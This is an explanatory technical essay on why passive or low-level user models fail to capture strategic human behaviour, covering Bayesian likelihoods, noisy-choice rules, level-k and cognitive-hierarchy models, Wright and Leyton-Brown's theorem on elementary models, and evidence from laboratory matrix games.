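# Why simple user models cannot account for strategic human behaviour

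## User models and their levels

A user model is a computer system's working assumption about how a person's actions depend on their goals and situation. Recommender systems, tutoring programs and AI assistants all need one because they learn about people mostly from their actions, and they can't infer a goal from an action without assuming how the two are related. The usual assumption is that people simply respond to whatever is in front of them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, describes a person who enjoys a cat video but doesn't "like" it, because she believes a "like" would fill her feed with cat videos and she prefers many other kinds of video. Some people in the paper's survey reported ignoring content they like for this reason.

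A strategic user is a person who, like this viewer, chooses actions partly by anticipating how the system will respond. The computer scientists Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023) claim in *Modeling needs user modeling* that the simpler kinds of user model cannot account for such people. Judging that claim first requires understanding how a system draws a conclusion about a person from an action.

### From an action to a belief about the person

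In the form that Çelikok and colleagues have in mind, a user model works as a likelihood: for each goal or taste the person might have, it gives the probability of each action. The system also needs a prior, meaning the probability of each goal before the action. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

A goal gains probability if it made the action more likely than the rival goals did.

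The likelihood still needs a rule for how goals turn into actions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one rule can cover many sorts of human feedback, from demonstrating a task to switching a robot off. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the person:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

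The number β, called the precision, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. AI researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality, and game theorists call the same formula logit quantal response. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, the person picks the better one half the time at a precision of 0, about 73% of the time at a precision of 1, and about 95% of the time at a precision of 3. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling the precision, and adding a constant to every value has no effect.

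The rule also requires a list of what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues point out that switching a robot off is informative because the person could have left it running. Leaving a video without a "like" is also a choice, so a system can learn from it.

Suppose a person who enjoys cat videos values pressing "like" one unit more than not pressing it, and a person who does not enjoy them values it one unit less. With a precision of 2, the first person presses the button 88% of the time and the second 12%. A system that starts with a 50% probability that a person enjoys cat videos will lower it to 12% after one video without a "like" and to 2% after a second.

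This is wrong for the viewer in the example because the value of a "like" included only the current video. Bayes' rule and the noise did not cause the error. Suppose the flood of cat videos subtracts a further three units from the value of a "like" for either person. Both then almost always hold back, so a missing "like" provides hardly any information about taste, and the system's estimate stays within a percentage point of 50%. The same formula can therefore be used for a very simple or very elaborate user model, depending on which consequences the value includes.

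The noisy-choice rule remains the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on training language models from human comparisons of their outputs, describes it as the standard model of human decision-making, usually with a fixed precision that represents the overall noisiness of the feedback. In practice, a model needs some noise, because the likelihood of a whole record of behaviour is the product of the likelihoods of the single actions, and one action with zero probability would give the whole record zero probability. But noise cannot capture all the ways in which people depart from optimal choice, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues. It is also a poor substitute for a missing motive. The viewer who holds back is choosing well, but a system that knew her tastes and left out her expectations could allow for her behaviour only by lowering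 the precision, in effect treating her as careless.

### The four levels

Çelikok and colleagues sort user models into levels by what the user in the model can take into account. Their running example is an assistant that helps a chemist design a drug. The chemist often cannot specify which properties the molecule should have, because even experts do not know all of them or know some only implicitly. The assistant therefore proposes changes to the molecule and has to interpret the chemist's reactions.

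At level 0, the user pursues no goal. The assistant treats the chemist as a passive source of data and suggests whatever changes are best by its own standard. According to the 2023 paper, most systems worked at this level, recommender systems in particular. Gena (2026) finds in *Mind Modeling* that most user modelling still infers preferences and goals from behaviour without modelling the mental states behind it.

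At level 1, the user has a goal but does not think of the assistant as having one. The assistant tries to work out the chemist's goal and makes suggestions that serve it. Even an excellent suggestion can fail, because the chemist may not see the point of it.

A level-2 user pursues a goal and understands that the assistant pursues one too. The assistant can then take into account how the user will interpret its proposals. For example, it might draw the molecule so that the chemist can see why the change is useful.

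At level 3, the user also knows that the assistant will interpret the user's actions as directed at a goal. The 2023 paper gives no drug-design example for this level. One possible example is a chemist who rejects an acceptable molecule because accepting it would lead the assistant to search among similar molecules, when the chemist wants it to look elsewhere.

Çelikok and colleagues count only users at level 2 or above as strategic, borrowing a definition in which a strategic agent pursues its own goals and also responds to the goals of others. They mention a user who considers how a "like" will affect future recommendations. They claim that when users behave in complex strategic ways, "models below a certain level cannot explain or fit their behavior", but they offer no proof or data. They also do not say which level they mean. Level 2 is the natural reading, since they place the start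 of strategic behaviour there.

### Levels in game theory

The idea of levels comes from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games rather than how perfectly rational players would. People playing a game for the first time have no experience from which to predict the other players. According to *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025), researchers who model these first-time players as thinking only a few steps ahead most often use the level-k model or the cognitive hierarchy model.

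*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) gives the standard definition of level-k. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. For example, in a well-known guessing game, everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random players average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15.

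Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what the players believe about each other. In their model, a player who thinks k steps ahead expects a mixture of players who think 0 to k − 1 steps ahead, in their true relative proportions, and overlooks anyone who thinks as far or further. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average. With an average of 1.5 steps, a two-step player in the guessing game expects 40% random players and 60% one-step players. Their guesses would average 40, so the two-step player picks about 27, whereas a level-2 player would pick 22.

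Both models can also include the noisy-choice rule, so that players tend towards the best response without always choosing it. Game theorists then add "quantal" to the model's name.

### How the numbering schemes compare

Researchers have numbered the levels of user models in at least three ways. Before the 2023 scheme, *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorted user models by how far they assume that the user adapts to the system. An L1 model prescribes the user's behaviour in advance and learns nothing from the interaction. An L2 model learns a profile of the user's tastes or goals but still assumes that the user only reacts, as in recommender systems that suggest what similar people liked. An L3 model assumes that the user plans, but in an environment that stays the same. An L4 model assumes that the user plans around a system that is itself learning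 from them. The 2019 paper calls a model passive if it assumes that the user's feedback depends only on the current item, and active if it assumes that the user looks ahead to the system's next choice and answers so as to steer it. The paper tests this contrast in a word-guessing game.

Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, study a machine that asks questions and a person who answers. They place both on a single scale of levels, with people at the odd levels and the machine at the even ones.

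- A level-1 person answers literally, whatever the machine believes.
- A level-2 machine takes the answers literally, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and asks whatever will tell it most.
- A level-3 person has a view of what the machine believes and picks answers that will move it towards the truth.
- A level-4 machine expects this, and may also use a question to show the person what it believes.
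- A level-5 person can tell a question that seeks information from one that conveys it, as listeners do with a rhetorical question.

The table sets these schemes beside the level-k model. The 2024 column lists only the levels that describe people.

| What the model assumes about the person | 2023 scheme | 2019 scheme | 2024 scheme | Level-k model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves in a way fixed beforehand, with nothing to learn about the individual | none | L1 | none | 0, if the fixed behaviour is random |
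| Reacts to each item according to taste | 0 | L2 | 1 | 0, roughly |
| Pursues a goal and does not regard the system as pursuing one | 1 | L3, roughly | 1, roughly | 1, roughly |
| Pursues a goal and understands that the system pursues one too | 2 | L4, roughly | 3, roughly | 2, roughly |
| Understands, in addition, that the system will read the person's actions as aimed at a goal | 3 | L4, roughly | 3 | 3, roughly |
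| Understands, in addition, that the system may ask a question in order to convey something | none | none | 5 | no exact match |

Many of the levels match only loosely across schemes because the schemes measure different things. L1 in the 2019 scheme concerns whether the system learns from the interaction. An L1 model may contain a sophisticated planner, so L1 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of reasoning. The literal person in the 2024 scheme may be expressing a taste or pursuing a goal, so that category covers both level 0 and level 1 of the 2023 scheme.

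The two schemes differ more in what the person has to understand about the machine. The 2023 scheme classifies people by whether they credit the assistant with a goal, and the 2019 scheme by whether they plan around a system that adapts. The two usually go together, but the viewer with the cat video may think of the recommender as a device that counts likes and has no goal. The 2019 scheme still puts her at L4, because she plans around a system that changes in response to her. Read literally, the 2023 definitions could put her at level 1, since she pursues a goal and attributes none to the machine, although they are plainly meant to count users like her as strategic. She certainly does not fit a passive model, in which a response depends only on the item and the person's tastes.

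Level-k numbers are the least safe to carry over from game theory to user models. A level-0 player in game theory usually picks at random, whereas a level-0 user acts on their tastes. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018) also prove, in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, that strategic behaviour starts at level 1 or level 2, depending on how level 0 is specified. If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player can find the best response from their own payoffs alone, so strategic behaviour starts at level 2. If level-0 players respond to their own payoffs, a level-1 player has to consider the level-0 players' payoffs too, so it starts at level 1.

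### Fitting and explaining

Çelikok and colleagues claim in their 2023 paper that lower-level models "cannot explain or fit" strategic behaviour. Explaining and fitting are different standards. A model fits behaviour if it gives high probability to what people actually did, and Wright and Leyton-Brown score models this way in their 2013 comparison of game-theory models. But they treat explaining and fitting as the same thing, and contrast both with predicting choices that were not used to set the model's parameters. Çelikok and colleagues may also have meant only fitting when they used both words.

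The philosopher Woodward (1997), however, uses "explain" in a more demanding sense, in which an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. For a user model, the most important condition is the other agent, so a model explains a person's behaviour if it correctly predicts how that behaviour changes when the assistant changes. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, which holds that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people had adjusted their behaviour to the old one.

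Including beliefs and goals in a user model is not enough to meet this standard. Gena wants user models to contain explicit mental states in order "to explain behaviour, not merely predict it", and describes a care robot whose elderly user hesitates and does not mention the day's medication. The user may believe that they have already taken it, may have forgotten, or may be avoiding the subject. The hesitation could be equally probable under all three hypotheses. They are useful as explanations only if they lead to different predictions about what happens when the robot does something else, such as asking. A level-1 user model also contains a goal, but it can fail to specify how the person would respond to a different assistant.

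The viewer's case shows how the two standards interact. Suppose she enjoys ten cat videos and presses "like" on one of them. A passive model can explain this by assuming she presses the button 10% of the time. A strategic model that includes her expectation that likes will flood her feed can also arrive at 10%, so the two fit the record equally well. Suppose the platform then announces that likes will no longer affect her recommendations, and she believes it. The passive model still predicts 10%, while the strategic model predicts that she will press the button more often, since her only reason not to is gone.

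Say she then likes nine of the next ten. If the passive model uses one probability for all twenty videos, the best-fitting value is 50%, and the likelihood of the whole record is about one in a million. A strategic model that puts the probability at 10% before the announcement and 90% after it gives the same record a likelihood of about one in 670, roughly 1,600 times higher. The passive model had failed to explain her behaviour all along, but it fit the record poorly only once the record included a change in the system. Records from a recommender that never changes may not reveal this failure, however long they are.

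## Why a lower-level model cannot represent strategic behaviour

Çelikok and colleagues borrow their definition of "strategic" from Wright and Leyton-Brown, who proved that a large class of decision rules cannot produce strategic behaviour by players in games, however complicated the rules are. Çelikok and colleagues do not prove that simple user models fail for strategic users, but much of Wright and Leyton-Brown's argument also applies to people who use assistants.

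### Defining strategic behaviour

Game theorists usually distinguish strategic players from nonstrategic ones by whether they form beliefs about other players. But the same rule can often fit both descriptions. For example, the maxmax rule always chooses the action with the highest possible payoff. It depends only on the player's own payoffs, but it is also the best response to a belief that everyone else will do whatever makes the player's favourite outcome possible. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore define strategic behaviour by how a player's choices change when the payoffs change, rather than by what the player thinks.

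Their games are tables of payoffs. Each player picks an action without seeing what the others pick, and each combination of actions gives every player a payoff. A behavioural model is any function that takes such a table and returns a probability for each of one player's actions. In the 2020 version of the paper, a model is strategic if it meets two conditions:

- **Other-responsive:** there is at least one pair of games in which the player's own payoffs are the same, the other players' payoffs differ, and the player behaves differently.
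- **Dominance-responsive:** the player behaves differently in any two games of the same size if an action is strictly dominant in one and strictly dominated in the other. A strictly dominant action pays the player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. A strictly dominated action always pays less than some particular alternative.

The first condition, other-responsiveness, represents attention to other people's incentives, and the second, dominance-responsiveness, represents a minimum of self-interest. Both are deliberately weak. A single pair of games is enough to make a player other-responsive, and a dominance-responsive player doesn't have to choose the dominant action. A rule that does not meet even these conditions is therefore nonstrategic by almost any standard.

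A player can meet one condition without the other. Someone who chooses the action with the highest average payoff to themselves is dominance-responsive but ignores other players' payoffs. Someone who tries to maximise the total payoff to all players is other-responsive but may accept any loss that gives someone else an equal gain.

### Reducing each outcome to one number

A strategic player needs to know the other player's payoff from each outcome, to help predict what the other player will do, and its own payoff, to choose a reply. Wright and Leyton-Brown define a class of rules, called elementary models, that cannot keep these two payoffs separate. An elementary model first turns each outcome into a single score, using the same formula each time. It can then use any calculation to choose an action from the table of scores.

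The class is large because the second step has no restrictions. Maxmax is elementary, with the player's own payoff as the score. So is maxmin, a cautious rule that picks the action with the best worst case. The score can also be the sum of the payoffs, for a player who wants the largest total, or the difference between them, for a player who wants equality.

The limit of one score per outcome would restrict nothing on its own, because a single number can encode both players' payoffs. If all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, the formula "100 × own payoff + other player's payoff" turns the pair (3, 1) into 301 and the pair (1, 3) into 103. The second step could recover both payoffs from the score and use them for strategic reasoning. Economists call this dimension smuggling.

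The 2020 version excludes the formula that produced 301 and 103 with a no-smuggling condition. A score satisfies this condition if it depends on only one player's payoff; Wright and Leyton-Brown call such a score dictatorial. Otherwise, for each player, there must be two combinations of payoffs that have the same score but give that player different amounts. The sum of the payoffs satisfies the condition because (3, 1) and (1, 3) both add up to 4. The excluded formula doesn't, because each of its scores stands for only one pair of payoffs.

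### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem in the 2020 version, a dominance-responsive model is strategic if and only if it is not elementary. Two small games show why an elementary model cannot be strategic. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| Game A | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

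| Game B | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

For the row player, the top row is strictly dominant in game A and strictly dominated in game B. Suppose the row player follows an elementary rule whose first step scores each cell by summing its payoffs. Every cell in both games scores 4, so the second step receives the same table and must return the same probabilities for both games. The player is therefore not dominance-responsive, and so isn't strategic. Replacing the second step with a huge neural network would change nothing, because the first step has already removed the difference between the games.

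The same argument works for any other permitted score that depends on the column player's payoff. The no-smuggling condition guarantees that there are two payoff combinations with the same score but different payoffs for the row player. Replacing (3, 1) and (1, 3) with those combinations produces another pair of games with identical scores. For example, if the score is just the column player's payoff, we can use (3, 1) and (1, 1).

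That leaves scores that depend only on the row player's own payoff. These differ between game A and game B, so the player can be dominance-responsive. But if only the column player's payoffs change, the scores and the row player's behaviour stay the same, so the player isn't other-responsive.

Conversely, a non-strategic model that is dominance-responsive cannot be other-responsive, so its predictions never depend on other players' payoffs. An elementary model can reproduce these predictions by keeping the player's own payoffs as scores, setting everyone else's to zero, and applying the original model to the resulting game.

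Both of the lower levels in the 2023 scheme are elementary if payoffs stand for what the user likes or wants. A level-0 user reacts according to taste and a level-1 user pursues a goal, so the user's own payoffs are enough to describe either. Neither level can therefore represent a user whose behaviour changes when only the assistant's goal changes. This is the most exact version of Çelikok and colleagues' claim that the theorem supports. It doesn't show how badly the lower levels fit, since an elementary model might match a strategic player in every game but one.

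### What the 2022 revision changed

The 2020 definitions have a loophole. A player could round every payoff down to a whole number and then reason strategically about the rounded game. A score that encodes both rounded payoffs satisfies the no-smuggling condition, because 1.2 and 1.4 round to the same number. The player is also not dominance-responsive, because swapping a row that pays 1.4 with a row that pays 1.2 makes no difference after rounding. The definitions would therefore classify this player as nonstrategic, even though the player reasons about the opponent in every game.

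In the 2022 revision, Wright and Leyton-Brown replace both conditions with ones that concern large differences. Domination aversion replaces dominance responsiveness. A player is domination-averse if the probability of their choosing any action gets arbitrarily close to zero when another action beats it by a wide enough margin. For a player who follows the noisy-choice rule with a precision of 2, a margin of about 2.3 units pushes the probability below 1%. The new condition also specifies the direction of the change. The old one accepted any change in behaviour, so in games with two rows even a player who always took the worse row would have satisfied it.

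The revision also replaces the no-smuggling condition. A score that depends on more than one player's payoff must now be "non-encoding", meaning that no value of the score narrows any player's payoff to a limited range. The sum still qualifies, since a total of 7 is compatible with any payoff to either player. The score that encodes rounded payoffs doesn't, because it determines each payoff to within one unit. The rounding player therefore now counts as strategic. The revised term for this is "weakly strategic", and everything else is "strongly nonstrategic".

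The theorem still holds with these changes: a domination-averse model is other-responsive if and only if it is not elementary. The proof uses the same two games but needs a larger gap between the payoffs. For example, if a player reacts reliably only to margins of more than 100 units, the payoffs can be (103, −99) and (1, 3), which both still add up to 4.

The revision also proves that averaging the predictions of several elementary models never yields a strategic one. Each model makes its prediction before the averaging, so no step of the calculation uses both players' payoffs, even if one model uses the player's own and another uses the opponent's. Suppose a model based on sums has a weight of 20% in the mixture. It gives the same probabilities in games A and B, so in one of them it must give the dominated row at least 50%. The mixture then gives that row at least 10%, however large the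 gap in payoffs becomes, so it isn't domination-averse.

Elementary rules applied one after another, however, can produce weakly strategic behaviour. Wright and Leyton-Brown construct a player who first discards any dominated actions and, if there are none, picks an action that could lead to the highest total payoff. The first rule makes this player domination-averse and the second makes it other-responsive, so it is weakly strategic. The line between simple rules and strategic behaviour is therefore less sharp than the main theorem suggests, but such sequences still cannot reproduce the standard models in which a player predicts an opponent and responds, including level-k models at level 2 and above.

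d’Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, put the revised definitions to practical use. They prove that an earlier neural network could reason strategically in the part meant for nonstrategic behaviour, and they build a replacement that cannot. Each score in their network is a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs. If one weight is zero, the score is dictatorial. Otherwise a loss to one player can always cancel out a gain to the other, so the score is non-encoding.

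Under their slightly different test, a model is nonstrategic if it cannot be written as a noisy best response to an opponent who favours any action that is better by a wide enough margin. This is closer to the everyday idea that a strategic player responds to a prediction of what someone else will do. None of the revisions helps a user model that contains only the user's own payoffs, since its predictions still cannot change when the assistant's goal changes.

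### From games to assistants

A passive user model leaves out the other agent more directly. It gives the probability of a response as p(response | item, tastes), which doesn't include the assistant's policy, the rule for deciding what to do after each response. For a person with fixed tastes, the model therefore predicts the same response to the same item under every policy. If that person responds differently under two policies, the model must be wrong about at least one of them. Mixing many passive users with different tastes doesn't help, because each user's predictions are the same under every policy, and so is their average.

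The size of the error depends on how much people's behaviour varies with the policy. Suppose a user likes a certain kind of video with probability 0.9 under one recommender and 0.1 under another, and half of the recorded responses come from each. Log loss, a common measure of fit, is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to each actual response. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. Predicting 50% every time gives a log loss of exactly 1 bit per response.

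A passive model has to use a single probability for both recommenders. Half of all the responses are likes, so its best prediction is 0.5, which costs 1 bit. A model that includes the policy can predict 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, and its loss is

−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits.

The difference of 0.531 bits is the information that the recommender's identity carries about the response. More data cannot reduce it, because 0.5 is already a passive model's best prediction. Over a hundred responses, the difference makes the passive model's likelihood about 10^16 times lower.

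The passive model's overall score is worst when the two recommenders are equally common in the data. The next table shows the losses, in bits per response, as the second recommender becomes rarer.

| Share of responses from the second recommender | Best single prediction | Overall loss | Excess over a model that includes the policy | Loss under the second recommender alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
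| 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.860 | 0.584 | 0.115 | 2.57 |
| 1% | 0.892 | 0.494 | 0.025 | 2.91 |
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.469 | 0 | 3.00 |

Further down the table, the overall fit improves but the predictions for the second recommender get worse. A developer whose data come almost entirely from the current recommender would see an excellent score, but after a switch to the second recommender, the same model would do three times as badly as a coin toss.

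The loss also shrinks quickly as people adjust less. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, a passive model loses 0.007 bits per response on an equal mix. The model still cannot represent the difference, but few developers would notice or care. Whether lower-level models fit badly in practice therefore depends on how strongly people respond to the systems they use, which is an empirical question.

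### When a passive model fits perfectly

A passive model can fit a strategic user if the recommender never changes, as in the last row of the table. The effect of the user's expectations about the recommender is then indistinguishable from a taste, as it was for the viewer before the platform's announcement. The claim that passive models cannot fit strategic users therefore applies only across different recommenders, or when one recommender changes over time.

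Two-player zero-sum games are a similar exception. Whatever one player wins the other loses, so each player's payoffs reveal the opponent's. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that an elementary rule can then find the equilibrium, the outcome in which each player's choice is the best response to the other's. The rule works only because the game is zero-sum. Applied to any other game, it would still choose as if that game were zero-sum.

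When an assistant fully shares the user's goal, their payoffs are always equal, so the user's payoffs determine the assistant's, as they do in a zero-sum game. A model that contains only the user's goal could therefore represent even a very sophisticated user of this assistant. It would fail once the same user met an assistant with a different goal, such as one that earns a commission on what it recommends.

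A passive model can also fit several systems at once if its parameters or inputs carry information about the policy. Suppose the developer estimates the user's tastes separately for each recommender. The model will then represent the user as liking cat videos under one recommender and disliking them under the other, and it will fit both records perfectly. Or suppose the "item" includes a notice explaining how the platform uses likes, or the full list of past recommendations. The prediction can then vary with the policy.

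This is the assistant's version of dimension smuggling, and it needs a similar remedy. Tastes have to stay the same when only the assistant changes, and the item cannot include clues to the policy. With those restrictions, the argument against passive models is sound but close to true by definition, because a model that excludes the policy cannot represent its effects. The argument is still useful because developers can easily overlook the exclusion when all their data come from one system.

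### Whether foresight is enough

An adequate user model therefore has to include the assistant's policy in some form. But level 2 requires more, since a level-2 user understands that the assistant pursues a goal. It isn't clear that the viewer who withholds a "like" needs to understand this.

Wright and Leyton-Brown note in the 2020 version that researchers use "strategic" in two senses. In the sense they adopt, a strategic agent takes account of other agents and their incentives. In the other sense, an agent is strategic if it pays any attention to the effects of its own actions when deciding how to get what it wants. The opposite of strategic in this second sense is short-sighted, and even an agent alone in its environment can be either. The viewer is clearly strategic in the second sense.

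One can write her situation as a game in which the recommender chooses a policy. The table shows only the viewer's payoffs.

| | Likes steer the feed | Likes have no effect on the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Press "like" | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

With a precision of 2, she presses "like" about 10% of the time if she expects the first policy and about 90% if she expects the second. Suppose one recommender earns more for its owner by letting likes steer the feed and another earns more by ignoring them, while the viewer's own payoffs are the same in both games. A level-2 viewer works out which policy suits each recommender and adjusts, so she is other-responsive. The 2022 revision uses games with this structure to prove that anyone who responds to a prediction of a self-interested opponent is other-responsive. By contrast, a viewer who considers both policies equally likely values a "like"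 at zero and presses it half the time with either recommender, which matches the passive model's best prediction.

But a third viewer might treat the recommender as part of her environment, like a thermostat. She has noticed that likes bring more of the same, so a "like" is worth −1.1 to her. If she learns that likes no longer have any effect, the value rises to 1.1 and she starts to press the button. She needs only her own payoffs to decide, so she is nonstrategic by the formal definition, yet she behaves exactly as the level-2 viewer does with each recommender. Whether her behaviour counts as strategic depends on whether the modeller describes the recommender as a player or as part of the environment.

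Çelikok and colleagues' example of a strategic user therefore doesn't require a level-2 model. A level-1 model would be enough if it included the user's expectations about how the recommender works. The user may not even need foresight. Wright and Leyton-Brown mention learning rules for repeated games that many players could follow by considering only their own payoffs. A viewer could similarly have learned that pressing "like" tends to turn out badly, without predicting what the recommender would do.

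These explanations are hard to separate while the recommender stays the same, but they lead to different predictions when it changes. Suppose the platform switches to a recommender that aims for variety and therefore ignores likes, and the viewer believes what the platform tells her about the change.

| How the viewer decides | Platform explains that likes no longer affect the feed | Platform announces only the new aim | After several weeks of use |
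|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to each video by taste | No change | No change | No change |
| Has learned from experience that likes turn out badly | No change | No change | Presses more |
| Predicts the recommender as a mechanism | Presses more | No change | Presses more |
| Predicts the recommender from its goal | Presses more | Presses more | Presses more |

A passive model is wrong about all but the first of these viewers. A model with foresight but no theory of the recommender's goal wrongly predicts that the first two will respond to the platform's explanation. It is wrong about the last viewer only from the announcement of the new aim until she would have noticed its effects anyway.

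That period may hardly matter for a recommender with one familiar button. It probably matters more for an assistant that can do many things, because a user cannot learn from experience how it will respond in every situation, but can use a belief about its goal to predict what it will do in situations she has never seen. Suppose a chemist hears that the drug-design assistant now favours molecules that are cheap to make. If she thinks of the assistant as pursuing a goal, she may interpret its next suggestion differently and so reject it, whereas if she thinks of it as a mechanism, she will go on as before until its suggestions have visibly changed.

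The claim by Çelikok and colleagues is therefore strongest for models that leave out foresight. Moving from level 1 to level 2 is necessary only for users who change their behaviour because of what they believe the assistant's goals are, before they have learned what it does.

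## How well lower-level models fit people playing games

A model that cannot represent strategic behaviour may still predict most of what people do. Laboratory games are good for measuring how much it fails to predict, because the experimenter sets every player's payoffs and researchers can fit rival models to the same choices. Most of these researchers fit versions of the level-k model, in which a level-1 player, much like a level-1 user, needs to know only their own payoffs, and a level-2 player also needs to know the opponent's.

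### The guessing game

The best-known evidence for levels comes from the guessing game, in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. A level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. Perfectly rational players who expected each other to be perfectly rational would all pick 0.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), students played this game in groups of 15 to 18. Their first-round choices averaged 37, with a median of 33. The choices clustered around 33 and 22, and few were near 0. Picking 33 is the best response to people who pick at random, so explaining that cluster requires no theory of what the others want. The cluster at 22 is harder to explain without such a theory, because a player has a reason to pick 22 only if the others are trying to win too.

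The two clusters would be weak evidence on their own, because a model with no reasoning in it could fit them by assigning high probabilities to 33 and 22. But Nagel also ran the game with a target of half the average, for which levels 1 and 2 predict 25 and 12.5. Choices fell accordingly, to a median of 17, whereas the model with no reasoning would have predicted no change.

Guesses also fell in later rounds, once players had seen the earlier averages. A player who just takes two thirds of the last average will guess lower each time without reasoning any more deeply. After an average of 37, that player picks about 24, and if everyone does the same, the next guess is about 16. The first round is therefore better evidence of people's levels than the later ones.

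### One-shot matrix games

In the guessing game, everybody has the same aim. Matrix games, which are written as payoff tables, are a better test because researchers can vary the two players' payoffs separately. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 different games against changing opponents and received no feedback between games, so nobody could learn from experience.

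Each model's "completeness" score measures its fit on a scale where a model that predicts random choice scores 0% and a neural network trained to predict the choices directly from the payoffs scores 100%. Nash equilibrium, which assumes perfectly rational players with correct beliefs about each other, scored only 24%. The models in the table all include noisy choice and risk aversion.

| Model of the player | Same noise in every game | Noise varies by game |
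|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 82% | 91% |
| Level 2, expects opponents to be as noisy as oneself | 79% | 87% |
| Level 2, has a separate expectation about opponents' noise | 86% | 94% |
| Level 3, has a separate expectation about opponents' noise | 86.5% | 94% |

A level-1 model, which ignores the opponent's payoffs, scores 82%. In the first column, level 2 beats it by four points, but only when the model allows people to misjudge how noisy their opponents are. Level 3 adds almost nothing.

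The gap is small partly because in many of these games one action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Level 1 and level 2 then favour the same action, so these games cannot be used to tell the two apart. An average over all the games therefore understates how much level 1 misses when the opponent's incentives matter.

In the second column, level 1 reaches 91%, which beats every model in the first column. But in this column a neural network sets the amount of noise for each game, and its input is the whole payoff table, including the opponent's payoffs. The model can therefore predict nearly equal odds for each choice in the games where the opponent's incentives make the level-1 choice unattractive. This is a mild form of the dimension smuggling that Wright and Leyton-Brown had to rule out, and it means the 91% comes from a model that takes the other player into account.

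d’Eon and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because their network ElementaryNet provably cannot reason strategically. They compared it with GameNet, an earlier network that was among the best predictors of play in matrix games. Each network has a first part that predicts the behaviour of level-0 players, to which the modeller can add players who respond to that prediction. The data came from 12 earlier studies, with 366 games and 26,553 choices. As the results depended heavily on which games landed in the test set, they repeated the whole procedure 250 times with different splits.

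ElementaryNet alone did far worse than GameNet and did not even match a cognitive hierarchy model with two parameters. Adding one level of responding players made its performance statistically indistinguishable from GameNet's.

ElementaryNet initially failed because it cannot predict the opponent's behaviour from the opponent's payoffs and then respond using its own. The added players supply that ability. Lack of flexibility can't explain the failure, since ElementaryNet can imitate a noisy level-1 player, a cautious player, a player who wants fairness and many others. With two or three levels of responding players, its predictions became substantially worse, possibly because the larger models overfitted the data.

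The two studies suggest different things about how much strategic reasoning matters, probably partly because they used different games. Zhu and colleagues drew payoffs at random, while experimenters often design games to tell theories apart. Of the 366 games in the ElementaryNet data, 200 come from a study by Fudenberg and Liang. According to *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (Chui, Hartline and Wright, 2023), Fudenberg and Liang started from the premise that level 1 is a reasonable approximation of how people play a new game, and then had an algorithm generate games in which it fails. A figure for how well level 1 fits people therefore means little without a description of the games.

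Chui and colleagues also found that improving a model's lowest level can matter more than the choice of strategic model built on it. They used three-by-three games with random payoffs and replaced the usual random level-0 player with a mixture of simple rules, such as going for the highest possible payoff, avoiding the worst one or looking for a fair outcome. This change accounted for most of the improvement in fit, though the best model still combined the richer level 0 with a cognitive hierarchy. Someone who compares a strategic model with a crude nonstrategic one may therefore credit strategic reasoning with gains that a better set of simple rules would also have produced.

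### How a network can reason strategically without levels

GameNet's first part, with no responding players added, performed surprisingly well, about as well as a five-parameter cognitive hierarchy model that explicitly represents players' reasoning about their opponents. This might suggest that a flexible model of level-0 behaviour is good enough without higher levels.

d’Eon and colleagues show why this does not follow. GameNet's first part receives both players' payoff tables. In each layer it can form weighted sums of tables, turn negative numbers into zeros, and replace every entry with the largest entry in its row or column. These operations are enough to compute a noisy best response to an opponent who follows the maxmax rule. The following game is an example, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

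| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 2 | 1, 7 |
| Bottom | 3, 5 | 4, 0 |

The first layer finds the column player's highest payoff in each column, which is 5 for Left and 7 for Right. The second layer compares these with the overall maximum of 7 and produces a table with ones under Right and zeros under Left, which represents the prediction that the column player will choose Right. The third layer adds a large bonus to the row player's payoffs under Right, subtracts a constant from the whole table and turns anything negative into zero. This leaves only zeros under Left and keeps the difference between 1 and 4 under Right. The output step then applies the noisy-choice rule, which picks Bottom 95% of the time when the precision is 1.

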